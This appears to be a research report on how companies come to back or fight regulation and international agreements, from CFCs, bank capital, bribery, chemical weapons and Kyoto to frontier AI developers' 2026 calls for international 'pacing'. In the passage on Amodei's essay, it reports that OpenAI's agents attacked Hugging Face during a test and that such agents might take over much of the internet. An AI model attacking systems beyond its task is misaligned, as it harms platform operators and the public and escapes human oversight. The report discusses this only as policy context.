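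In a made-up example where α is 100, each firm earns about 1,111 without the rule. If the rule adds 2 to the first firm's unit cost and 10 to the second's, the first earns about 1,248 and the second about 747. If it instead adds 6 to the first firm's unit cost and still adds 10 to the second's, the first earns only about 1,067, so it loses from the rule even though its added cost is lower than its rival's. The first firm gains only if its added cost is less than half of its rival's. At most one of the two firms can gain, but more than one can when more firms compete.

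So being slightly better prepared than competitors shouldn't be enough to make a company want regulation. The aluminium producer Alcoa had a bigger advantage. It got nearly 70% of its smelting power from hydroelectric dams under long-term contracts, while its American competitor Noranda relied on a utility that burned mostly coal. In 2009 the House of Representatives passed a bill to cap carbon emissions and let companies trade permits. Kennard reports that Alcoa was among the bill's loudest supporters, although the industry faced strong foreign competition. Noranda threatened to move to Mexico.

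To see whether this was typical, Kennard collected data on which firms lobbied for the 2009 bill. She could not observe each firm's expected costs, so she estimated them from location, since the bill would make electricity more expensive in places that relied on coal. Firms whose competitors faced high costs were significantly more likely to lobby in favour. Location is a rough measure that may also capture local politics, because a company in a coal state has other reasons to oppose a carbon bill.

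Kennard also compared manufacturers' share returns after the House vote with the returns she would have expected given the wider market. Returns were worse than expected on average, but in many industries a minority of firms did better. Investors apparently thought some companies would profit from a costly law. The bill stalled in the Senate, so nobody could check whether they were right.

Firms sometimes ask for stricter rules on their own products. *For Safety or Profit?* (Perlman, 2019) begins with the chemical company Syngenta, which sued the US Environmental Protection Agency in 2002 for failing to ban a pesticide. Syngenta had previously held the patent and been the only seller. When a patent expires, other companies can sell cheap copies. Lab Manager's *Pesticide Companies Leverage Regulations for Financial Gains* explains that a ban removes the copies and pushes farmers towards newer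 products still under patent.

Perlman built a formal model of when firms would seek such rules and tested it on two decades of changes to American agrochemical standards. She argues that companies get the standards they want partly by choosing what scientific information to give regulators. Her explanation is convincing for the Syngenta case. But older pesticides may also be more dangerous, or scientists may have had more time to find their dangers, so a company can profit from a ban that is justified.

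Open models that match what a leading developer was selling a year or so earlier are something like an expired patent for AI. On Perlman's account, a developer should become more supportive of strict rules for a given level of capability once anyone can download a model that has it. This prediction is testable because the dates when open models catch up are public. The developer also knows more about its own models' dangers than any regulator does, so it can influence the rules through the test results it shares.

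Exposure to international trade may also affect firms' views of international rules. Genovese (2019) argues that pollution costs alone rarely determine a sector's view of climate agreements. High-polluting sectors that trade a lot should be more sensitive to climate regulation because they are less able to absorb its costs. This fits the earlier example of a developer that lost more from a domestic rule than from an international one because foreign rivals took its sales.

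*Market responses to global governance*, a study of European firms that received free carbon permits between 2005 and 2008, argues that when domestic rules are lenient, firms can gain from international agreements that help keep those rules lenient. An AI developer might likewise support a compute agreement that made mild reporting rules the accepted standard, because this would weaken the case for stricter ones.

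The costs of assets such as an old power plant change slowly, so they can't easily explain why a company reverses its position within two years, as OpenAI did on state laws. In *How foes become allies*, Vormedal and Meckling (2023) treat a firm's position as something that can change over several rounds of policymaking. This fits frontier AI bills better, since each new bill followed a fight over the last one. A study of a single bill, such as Kennard's, may therefore record a company's position while it is still changing.

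### Whether diplomatic help works

Diplomatic support for companies abroad is hard to measure because most of it is private. If an ambassador persuades a minister to pay an American company what it is owed, researchers usually don't see the conversation or the dispute. Gertz (2017), in *Commercial Diplomacy and Political Risk*, addressed this problem by studying periods when the United States had no ambassador in a country.

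American ambassadors leave their posts every two and a half years on average, and the gap before the next one arrives can last from less than a week to more than a year. The gaps depend mostly on American politics, such as how long the Senate takes to confirm a nominee. Gertz found almost no relationship between how common the gaps were and whether a country was poor, risky or unfriendly. The gaps therefore work somewhat like an experiment in which some investors temporarily lose their ambassador's help.

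Gertz treated formal arbitration as a sign that quiet negotiation had failed. Investment treaties let a foreign company bring a claim against a government before an international tribunal. Claimants spend $4.4 million on average at the main tribunal, and a case takes nearly five years, so most would rather settle. American investors were significantly more likely to start a case when the US ambassador's post in the host country was empty. The effect was strongest in countries with weak rule of law, where officials negotiate each case separately and an ambassador can influence the result.

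Gertz gives the example of AES, an American power company that won two contracts in Bangladesh in the late 1990s. The government threatened to cancel one because it did not want a single company to hold both, although no rule forbade it. The American ambassador met the prime minister and other senior officials, and AES kept both.

This is the best evidence that support abroad changes outcomes, but it is indirect. Gertz counted cases filed, so he could not tell how much money diplomatic help won for investors. Host governments might also treat American companies worse when there is no ambassador to complain, so the additional cases could reflect more disputes rather than fewer settlements. Under either explanation, an ambassador would help the investor.

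Investment treaties don't seem to have replaced diplomatic help for investors. *Legalization, Diplomacy, and Development* (Gertz, Jandhyala and Poulsen, 2018) examined American diplomatic action in 219 investment disputes across 73 countries. The United States was as likely to intervene in developing countries that had ratified an investment treaty with it as in those that had not. It rarely used coercion.

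Governments also have their own reasons to help companies. *Commercial Diplomacy and American Foreign Policy* (2016) argues that since the end of the Cold War, supporting American businesses abroad has served the US government's aim of getting developing countries to reform how they treat investors. So when a company gets the help it asked for, its request may not be the reason. The same applies to the requests OpenAI and Google made for the AI Action Plan.

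If Gertz's result applies to AI, American pressure should achieve more where officials make individual deals than where they apply general laws. Two cases roughly fit this prediction. The EU's rules for the largest models took effect on schedule despite American objections, while Stargate UAE depended on an arrangement between two governments. But two cases are limited evidence, and the Emirati government wanted the data centre anyway. Gertz also studied disputes over existing investments, which differ from attempts to persuade a foreign parliament to change a law.

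### The same firm at home and abroad

None of these studies tracks a company as it opposes a rule at home and asks the same government for help abroad. The argument that multinationals commonly do both combines separate research on trade agreements, domestic regulation and diplomacy. This could be misleading because each area of research covers a different set of large international firms. For example, the investors who needed an ambassador's help in Gertz's study may not have been in dispute with any regulator in Washington.

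The closest design is in a study by In-Song Kim and Helen Milner, which Kalyanpur describes on his blog, *The Price of Power*. They followed publicly traded American firms from 1999 to 2019 to see how a firm's lobbying changed once it became multinational. They compared each firm with its own past and with firms that did not go abroad, which removes many of the permanent differences between companies. This is a good way to find out whether foreign business changes what a company lobbies about, but showing whether the company opposed the domestic rules it lobbied on would take more work.

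AT&T, Chevron, Boeing and Pfizer were among the biggest spenders on lobbying over trade agreements, and their industries are heavily regulated at home. Researchers could code these companies' positions on domestic bills from public statements, as Blanga-Gubbay and colleagues did for trade, and add whatever they could find of the companies' requests for diplomatic help.

*Opening the Black Box of Finance* (2019) uses political action committee donations to examine whether financial firms with investments in poorer countries favour American military intervention that makes those investments safer. Like Gertz's work, it covers the state's role abroad but not what the same firms wanted from regulators at home.

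### Applying the results to AI developers

These studies estimate averages across many firms, but only a few companies develop frontier AI, and their leaders disagree about how dangerous the technology is. Knowing that 80% of firms in some situation oppose a rule would be much less useful for predicting Anthropic's position than for predicting how an industry with 500 companies would respond. Frontier AI developers also differ from the firms studied in size and experience. The average firm lobbying on trade agreements had about 159,000 employees, many times more than Anthropic or OpenAI, and decades of experience in the markets it wanted to open.

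Each firm's lobbying may also matter more in AI because there are few firms. In Blanga-Gubbay and colleagues' model, smaller supporters of an agreement leave the lobbying to larger ones. An AI developer can't count on other developers to lobby for it, because they may want something different and officials can call all the chief executives. Effects that look small in a study of hundreds of manufacturers could therefore be larger in AI.

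AI companies' interests also change faster. Alcoa's advantage rested on power contracts that lasted for years, while a developer that finds an audit easy this year may release a riskier model next year. A five-year arbitration would outlast several generations of models. A developer may therefore value quick intervention by its government even more than the investors Gertz studied did, and may care less about what a treaty gives it a decade later.

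National security is a bigger problem for the comparison. The trade studies cover governments that mostly wanted to open markets and firms that mostly wanted to sell. The US government may block a profitable AI sale whatever the company wants, and Nvidia's long fight over the H200 has no close equivalent in tariff data. A developer's security arguments may also persuade officials for reasons unrelated to its lobbying spending, which would make its lobbying look more effective than it was.

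The finding on foreign suppliers probably applies best to AI developers. Firms in the trade study spent more lobbying on an agreement when it gave them better access to imported inputs, and AI developers depend on advanced chips made mostly in Taiwan. This suggests they would oppose tariffs on those chips, even if they would welcome a ban on Chinese models. But unlike the textile and aluminium companies in these studies, AI developers can need their own government's permission to use a vital input abroad. A developer that needs export licences for a data centre in Abu Dhabi has a reason to avoid antagonising US officials over other rules, so its silence on a compute bill may reveal less about what it wants than Alcoa's or Noranda's lobbying did.

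## How industries behaved when international agreements were negotiated

The earlier payoff example suggests that firms will back an international agreement when they face or expect regulation at home, the agreement would bind their foreign rivals, and they can afford to comply. Histories of the negotiations on ozone-depleting chemicals, bank capital, foreign bribery, chemical weapons and greenhouse gases offer a test of this idea. They can show whether a company changed its position before or after a rule appeared at home, which the statistical studies mostly can't.

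### DuPont and the Montreal Protocol

In the mid-1970s the American company DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997) reports that DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant danger, but also asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for better evidence. According to *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by Greenpeace, the company's chairman called the theory "a science fiction tale" within weeks of an advertisement repeating the promise.

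Large American consumer-goods companies began dropping CFC aerosols in 1975, and the US government then banned most of them. European governments rejected a similar ban. Because of the American action, US producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market and were left with spare factories and low prices.

In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed restricting other uses of CFCs, and DuPont helped organise an industry alliance to resist. The threat of regulation soon faded because the Reagan administration was unsympathetic to more regulation and the National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of ozone loss to between 2% and 4%. DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes, which would have cost customers more than CFCs did.

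In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the EPA for failing to act, and a settlement required the agency to make a decision on domestic CFC production by 1986. According to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, the administration knew that without a treaty, only American companies would be barred from using CFCs. DuPont's environmental manager for CFCs and the head of the industry alliance both thought strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for international limits.

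DuPont wanted 20 to 30 years to replace CFCs, while the EPA wanted to end their production within ten. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut by 2000. DuPont preferred this to the stricter domestic rule it feared, but its support depended on assurances from US officials that European producers would gain no advantage. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and DuPont announced within a week that it would stop making CFCs. Governments agreed to a full phase-out in 1990.

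DuPont said it had followed the science. That explains its 1988 announcement fairly well, but its change of position in 1986 less well, because scientists still disagreed then about what had caused the ozone hole. Science did partly influence the 1986 decision, since DuPont's own researchers had modelled the growth in CFC production and concluded that it would cause significant ozone loss.

Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on profit. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin margins. DuPont expected to sell the substitutes for five to ten times as much, and only a few large chemical companies could make them. Customers would not switch while they could still buy CFCs, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. Small producers, especially in developing countries, were the main losers, much as the theory of raising rivals' costs predicts.

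*Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith, 1998) notes that the CFC patents expired in the 1940s, which counts against some observers' suggestion that DuPont changed its position on CFCs because its patents were running out. Smith also finds no change of management that could account for the shift. Fear of lawsuits might have mattered, though Maxwell and Briscoe don't list it among the company's reasons.

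DuPont had identified several substitutes by the late 1970s, so their existence can't by itself explain when the company changed its position. It stopped researching them when the threat of regulation faded and changed its position when the threat returned. This is good evidence that expected regulation at home mattered, though the scientific forecasts also became milder and then more alarming at about the same times.

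DuPont did not get everything it hoped for. Congress taxed windfall profits from the remaining CFCs and limited some of the substitutes, and electronics manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning instead of waiting for DuPont's replacement. A company that supports a treaty because it expects to profit can't be sure that governments won't regulate more than it wants.

### Bank capital and the Basel Accord

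A bank's capital is roughly the money its owners stand to lose before its depositors and other lenders do. Holding more capital makes a bank safer but usually makes its lending more expensive. After several developing countries stopped paying their debts in 1982, the Reagan administration asked Congress to increase funding for the International Monetary Fund. Legislators did not want to appear to be bailing out the banks that had made the loans, so in 1983 they told regulators to set stricter capital requirements and to seek similar ones abroad.

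American banks complained that they would lose business to Japanese banks, which held less capital and made over a third of international loans in the 1980s. If American banks had to meet a stricter standard, they wanted their competitors to meet it too.

Other governments were slow to agree. In January 1987 the United States and Britain announced a joint standard, which they could have applied to foreign banks operating in New York and London. The following year the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors from rich countries, agreed that international banks should hold capital equal to at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. An ordinary company loan of $100 million required $8 million of capital, while $100 million of home mortgages, weighted at half their value, required $4 million. Japan won a concession that let its banks count part of the unrealised gains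 on their shareholdings as capital.

*Redistributive Cooperation* (Oatley and Nabors, 1998) argues that American politicians wanted an international banking accord to solve a domestic problem, and that the accord deliberately shifted wealth between countries. In this account, other governments agreed only after the United States had used its power in financial markets to prevent them from keeping the existing arrangements. The usual explanation for such an accord is that every country gains from a safer banking system but none wants to tighten its rules alone.

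The two explanations are compatible, since legislators could have wanted both safer banks and a way to quieten the banks' complaints. American banks fit the proposition only loosely. They faced a rule at home and wanted foreign rivals bound too, but they mainly objected to unequal treatment rather than campaigning for an accord. The more useful lesson for a compute agreement may be how the United States and Britain used access to their markets to bring in countries whose banks gained from staying out.

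### Foreign bribery and the OECD Convention

In 1977 the United States became the first country to make bribing foreign officials a crime. Investigations after Watergate had uncovered secret corporate funds, and more than 400 American companies admitted to questionable or illegal payments worth over $300 million. Congress acted mainly because the scandals were weakening friendly governments during the Cold War, according to *Toward an Interest Group Theory of Foreign Anti-Corruption Laws* (Griffith and Lee, 2019). Companies from other countries could still bribe foreign officials. France and Germany let them deduct the bribes from their taxes, according to *Easier Done Than Said* (Gutterman, 2012).

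American business groups spent the next decade trying to weaken the law. In a 1981 government survey of 250 of the largest US companies, more than 30% of the respondents that did business abroad said the law had lost them sales. More than 60% of all respondents thought that, other things being equal, they could not compete with companies that faced no bribery ban. The Senate voted that year to soften the law, but opponents in the House held up the changes until 1988, when Congress passed much milder ones. Congress also told the president to seek an agreement through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Some lobbyists had asked Congress to let the president suspend the ban if the talks failed, but it did not.

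After the companies failed to remove the rule, they asked the government to extend it to their competitors. Gutterman notes that almost all the business groups that had fought the 1977 law later lobbied for the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, which countries signed in 1997. In May 1998, the chief executives of 35 companies, including Boeing and DuPont, urged the Senate to ratify the convention quickly.

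The OECD bribery convention requires each party to make foreign bribery a crime. The American companies wanted the parties' measures to be equivalent, and according to the preamble, this equivalence is "an essential object and purpose" of the convention (reprinted in Pieth, 2014, *The OECD Convention on Bribery*). But by 2017, 23 of the 43 countries that had ratified it had never prosecuted a case.

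When the United States implemented the Convention in 1998, Congress also extended the American law to foreign firms if any part of a bribery scheme touched US territory, for example because money passed through an American bank. Griffith and Lee argue that prosecutions under this power changed what foreign multinationals wanted. A German company that had to stop bribing for fear of American prosecutors was losing contracts to local competitors that didn't face that risk, so it had a reason to accept enforcement by Germany too. Britain, Germany, France and Brazil later began enforcing their own laws.

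Gutterman agrees that it made sense for American companies to want equal rules once they could not repeal the law, but asks why such powerful groups failed to repeal it. She argues that after Watergate no politician could publicly defend a vote to legalise bribery. Griffith and Lee stress that the companies did win lax enforcement. In the law's first ten years, the Securities and Exchange Commission, one of its two enforcers, brought only one case under the bribery provisions. Abbott and Snidal (2002), in *Values and Interests*, argue that it takes both moral values and material interests to explain international anti-corruption law. Lady (2022) thinks the campaign is bound to fail because governments care more about winning large contracts.

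All three conditions were present in this history, but they were not enough at first. American companies already supported an international ban in the 1981 survey, but the ban took another 16 years because other governments had no reason to give up their advantage. The history also suggests that a domestic rule has to be hard to remove, since American firms would have had little need for a treaty if Congress had repealed the ban in 1981. Some compute rules are easier to remove, as President Trump showed when he revoked Executive Order 14110.

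### Inspectors in chemical plants

American chemical companies once opposed international limits on chemical weapons. Some had made these weapons during the First World War, and they successfully lobbied the Senate not to ratify the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned their use. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a report for Congress, traces the industry's change in attitude to the Vietnam War, when public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange convinced manufacturers that military work could damage their image.

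In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned over 90% of US chemical production capacity, began to support a global ban on chemical weapons. Its members no longer made them, so a ban would cost them no sales. The association also thought it would do better to help write the treaty than to have one imposed on it, and it knew that opposing the treaty would look bad.

Inspection was the difficult part because many ordinary chemicals can be turned into weapons. Thiodiglycol, a solvent used in ballpoint pen ink, becomes mustard agent in a single step. Inspectors therefore had to enter commercial plants, and companies feared that some inspectors would steal trade secrets. The Federation of American Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC* reports that the association met American officials regularly, and that its president later told the Senate that the industry had helped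 write the inspection procedures and had tested them repeatedly.

In June 1991 the association and its foreign counterparts proposed extending inspections, at random, to any plant that could make the weapons or their ingredients. The draft treaty concentrated on plants making the chemicals most easily turned into weapons, and most of those were in Western countries. The change would share the burden with foreign competitors and make cheating harder. Negotiators accepted part of the proposal. The US government had first favoured the idea but later resisted it because it did not want inspectors in sensitive military facilities. Some developing countries also wanted fewer of their plants covered.

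Governments began signing the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993. Companies must report each year on listed chemicals above set quantities, and the inspection rules depend on how dangerous the chemicals are. At a plant making chemicals one step below actual weapons, inspectors give 48 hours' notice and may stay for 96 hours. At most lower-risk plants, they give 120 hours' notice, may stay for 24 hours, and may come no more than twice a year. Companies can cover sensitive equipment during a visit.

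The Convention also restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that don't join, which by 1997 gave the American industry a strong commercial reason to want ratification. In a letter quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Business backs the CWC*, the association's president warned that the United States could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in overseas sales if it did not act. The Senate approved the Convention that April, days before it came into force.

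The International Council of Chemical Associations later claimed that the industry had given the treaty its "full and unconditional support". But in 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment said the American industry's endorsement depended on careful inspection procedures. The 1993 account is more believable because it came from an outside body while the companies were still bargaining over the details.

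The companies did not expect Washington to impose such inspections on them alone, so the first condition was not met. But they did expect a treaty, which seems to have had a similar effect. They hedged in the way Meckling describes, though under pressure from an international negotiation instead of a domestic bill.

### The campaign against the Kyoto Protocol

In 1989, oil, coal, electricity and car companies and their trade associations set up the Global Climate Coalition, through which they opposed limits on greenhouse gases. *Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022) shows that the coalition contested climate science, paid for economic studies and tried to change public understanding of the problem. It spent between $500,000 and $2 million a year, according to Grist. In its first year it commissioned a study of what a 20% cut in carbon emissions would cost Americans.

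The Intercept (2022) reports that a 1994 communications plan suggested that industry spokespeople play down the findings of the UN's climate science panel. Brulle told the outlet that companies denied the science and argued for delay from the start, rather than one after the other. They also argued that other countries shouldn't tell Americans what to do, and pointed to China.

In July 1997, five months before the final talks in Kyoto, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy or that set limits for rich countries without committing developing ones. That November, the coalition coordinated spokespeople against the treaty, according to a memo held by the archive ClimateFiles. The Kyoto Protocol required rich countries to cut their emissions by an average of about 5% from 1990 levels and set no limits for China or India. President Clinton's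 administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. The coalition disbanded the next year.

Brulle concludes that the coalition played an important role in obstructing climate action in the United States and internationally. It's harder to say whether the coalition kept the United States out of the Kyoto Protocol. The Senate's unanimous vote suggests that opposition extended well beyond one lobby group, and unions and coal-producing states had their own reasons to object.

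All three conditions were missing. Congress was not close to limiting carbon emissions, the treaty left out major competitors, and coal and oil companies had no cheap way to comply. But the coalition had been fighting climate policy for years before negotiators decided to exempt developing countries, so including China would probably not have won it over. When a company says it can't accept a rule because foreign rivals would escape it, it is worth checking how the company acted before it could make that argument. BP and Shell left the coalition before it disbanded, so even companies selling the same product disagreed about opposing the treaty.

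### How far the conditions explain support

| Agreement | Regulation at home | Foreign rivals bound? | Affordable? | Position of the main US firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Expected by 1986 | Yes | Yes, and profitable for DuPont | DuPont in favour from 1986 |
| Basel Accord | In force from 1983 | Mostly | Yes, at some cost | Wanted equal rules if they had to have any |
| OECD Convention | In force from 1977 | On paper | Yes | In favour after failing to weaken the US law |
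| Chemical Weapons Convention | Not expected without a treaty | Yes | Yes | In favour, with conditions |
| Kyoto Protocol | Not expected | No, for China and India | No, for coal and oil | Global Climate Coalition against |

The Montreal and OECD cases fit the proposition best. Kyoto also fits, but it can't show which condition mattered most because none of them held. The chemical weapons talks are more informative. Rivals were bound and compliance was cheap, and companies supported the treaty even though regulation at home was unlikely.

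Foreign firms in the same negotiations provide some further evidence. European CFC producers faced little pressure at home and at first accepted limits only if production could keep growing. They later accepted stricter limits, perhaps because they also stood to profit from substitutes. European companies that paid bribes had no domestic rule against it and resisted one until American prosecutors could prosecute them. In both cases, European firms accepted rules later than American firms that had faced regulation at home, as the proposition predicts. But the bribery case shows that the pressure can come from a foreign government.

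Five chosen cases can suggest how companies come to support an agreement, but not how often they do. Four of the five produced agreements that the United States joined. Historians are much less likely to write about treaties that companies stopped before drafting began, so the selection probably makes business support look more common and more useful than it is.

### What is different about AI

Each agreement also differed from a possible limit on training compute in how firms could adapt, how governments could check compliance, and how strong the rivalry was between the states involved.

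| Agreement | Alternative for firms | Checking compliance | Rivalry between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | New chemicals at higher prices | Few producers, with reported output | Mostly commercial |
| Basel Accord | Raise capital or hold safer assets | Supervisors already saw banks' accounts | Commercial, among allies |
| OECD Convention | Compete without bribes | Hard, because bribery is secret | Commercial, among mostly friendly states |
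| Chemical Weapons Convention | None needed, as the companies had stopped making weapons | Reports and visits to plants | Military, easing as the Cold War ended |
| Kyoto Protocol | Few cheap ones at the time | Mostly from records of fuel use | Commercial, with China left unbound |
| Limit on training compute | Better algorithms, which could undo the limit | Large data centres are easier to find than to see inside | Commercial and military, between the United States and China |

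DuPont's substitutes did the same job as CFCs with much less harm to the ozone layer. Under a compute limit, the developer with the best algorithms might profit, but those algorithms would recreate the danger the limit was meant to prevent. A closer equivalent to DuPont's substitutes would be a safer kind of model that costs more to build and only a few companies know how to make. If a leading developer had one, it would have a commercial reason to want the unsafe kind banned everywhere. Without one, a strict limit looks more like the Kyoto Protocol to the companies it covers, because it restricts what they sell without offering a replacement.

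A duty to report large training runs and admit inspectors is closer to the Chemical Weapons Convention, because developers could keep selling their products while complying. The United States had about 20,000 chemical manufacturing plants in 1993, far more than the number of data centres able to train a frontier model. The Office of Technology Assessment thought companies could manage the risk of spying with good preparation, partly because competitors had many other ways to steal secrets. AI developers have more to lose from a single inspection that leaks secrets, because a rival that copies a model's parameters can run the model on chips it already owns, while a rival that learns how a chemical is made still has to build a factory.

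The chemical weapons talks were also the only ones of the five in which military rivals gave up a type of weapon. They took about two decades and succeeded as the Cold War ended, after Iraq's use of gas against Iran had made a ban more urgent. Neither the American nor the Chinese government shows the same willingness to give up advanced AI. The US government backed away from wider inspections to protect its own secrets after the chemical companies had agreed to open their plants, so governments could also resist AI inspections that developers accept.

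These histories also offer little evidence about Chinese developers. The firms that changed sides were mostly private companies that could press their governments for equal rules. Griffith and Lee decline to make a strong prediction about China even for bribery, because the state owns or influences many of its international businesses. DeepSeek, as a hedge fund's offshoot, may have commercial interests like those of an American developer, but it is unclear whether it could act on them in public against its government's wishes.

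## What developers have asked for internationally, and how governments answered

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed an international authority for AI similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. The authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as training compute, and could inspect systems and require audits. OpenAI also suggested limiting the "rate of growth in AI capability", according to Daily Sabah. That limit would apply to capability, though a project's training compute could still bring it under inspection.

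By March 2025 OpenAI was asking the White House to help American AI prevail over China's. In 2026 it again asked for international oversight, and this time Anthropic made similar requests.

### From a watchdog to "pacing"

In May 2026 OpenAI backed a global AI body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. In June Anthropic called for a mechanism to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. ThePrint's *Why Anthropic and Open AI want a global AI watchdog* (2026) quotes its co-founder Jack Clark as saying "you want the option" to do so. The following week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that an international organisation should make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed" (quoted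 in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*).

Altman's next proposal was milder. In a Financial Times article on 1 July, he asked for a US-led forum to set standards and analyse risks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Countries and companies that followed the rules would get access to the technology, so the forum could also help OpenAI sell abroad. Altman cited the IAEA as one model because it was founded while the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their arsenals. But SiliconANGLE points out that outsiders can see little of what happens in a data centre, whereas inspectors can physically examine an enrichment plant.

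Later that month, staff from rival AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they asked Washington to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, was struck by such agreement among bitter rivals. An employee's signature doesn't commit the employer, so the letter is better evidence of what researchers think than of what their companies would accept.

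Anthropic's chief executive adopted the phrase in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test that July. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

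Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do on its own. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". He stressed that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He also wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

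Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Hassabis expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk endorsed the call. He thought research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a release would do little to address Amodei's first worry, because a company could still use the unreleased model to build the next one.

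On 21 September OpenAI called for the United States to lead work on global technical standards, including for AI that improves itself, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts* (2026). Two days later Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council at its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Altman asked for common standards for testing models so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance, according to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026). He also asked for rapid incident reporting and secure channels between governments and technical experts.

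Amodei's list was similar but also included agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). In these accounts, neither man asked the Council for a body that could order a slowdown, although in June both companies had called for a way to slow development.

### Whether anyone has asked for a compute limit

The requests fall into a few types.

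| Date | Who | Type of request |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | OpenAI | Verification above a capability or compute threshold; coordinated pacing |
| June 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | Coordinated pacing |
| July 2026 | Altman | Common standards and risk analysis |
| July 2026 | Staff from rival developers | Tools for coordinated pacing |
| September 2026 | Amodei's essay | Verification; coordinated pacing |
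| 21 September 2026 | OpenAI | Common technical standards |
| 23 September 2026 | Altman at the UN | Common testing; incident reporting; verification |
| 23 September 2026 | Amodei at the UN | Common testing; incident reporting; verification; a ban on AI-developed biological weapons |
| – | Microsoft and Chinese developers | Not examined |

None of these requests is for a binding limit on training compute. A developer may have backed one elsewhere, but OpenAI and Anthropic, the two that have asked for the most, did not ask for one in their main statements.

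In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a US law to go with the international steps. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, rather than cap computing power, he would prefer to block the training or deployment of models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. An agency would set the thresholds, and he suggested no figures. The proposal is stricter than Anthropic's June framework, which would have let the government block a release but not a training run. But his proposal would be hard to turn into an agreement with China, because capability is harder than compute to check from outside.

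According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, OpenAI also published figures that month showing how its models' perplexity had improved during pretraining, the main training run, and proposed that other developers do the same to help pace AI development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so it falls as training improves. A limit on how fast it fell would cover gains from better algorithms, which a compute cap misses, as well as gains from extra compute. But it would probably miss much of what developers gain from reinforcement learning after the main run, and outsiders would need some way to check the figures.

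Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published his own warning on 22 November. He argued against a "handover" of society to AI and urged researchers to leave the "default path", as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He was addressing researchers, so the warning is weak evidence of what Meta would accept from governments.

### The answers from Washington, Beijing and others

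At the Security Council, the United States opposed a global regulatory body. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wanted governments to build their own expertise and share best practices. In Shenzhen in November, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation". The United States, which OpenAI had asked to lead, was therefore the government most openly opposed to an international regulator.

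France, which had convened the Council meeting, called for an international framework to regulate AI. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Neither country could do much by itself to regulate American or Chinese training runs.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders. That sounds closer to the developers' requests than the American position does, but the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and shut China out of global governance, according to Alberto. The newspaper had some grounds for this, because Amodei was asking China to cooperate on safety while supporting chip controls to keep it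 behind.

The US and Chinese governments have made some progress on incident reporting. They held their first AI dialogue in September, around the time of Xi's visit to Washington. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit produced no formal AI agreement, but that the two sides agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. According to VOA, the channel was still not operating in mid-November, and senior officials were relying on direct contact.

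Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to tell each other about, such as an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. The incident-reporting clauses in American bills therefore have some international importance, because the US government can't pass on a warning it never received from a developer. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that current relations allowed.

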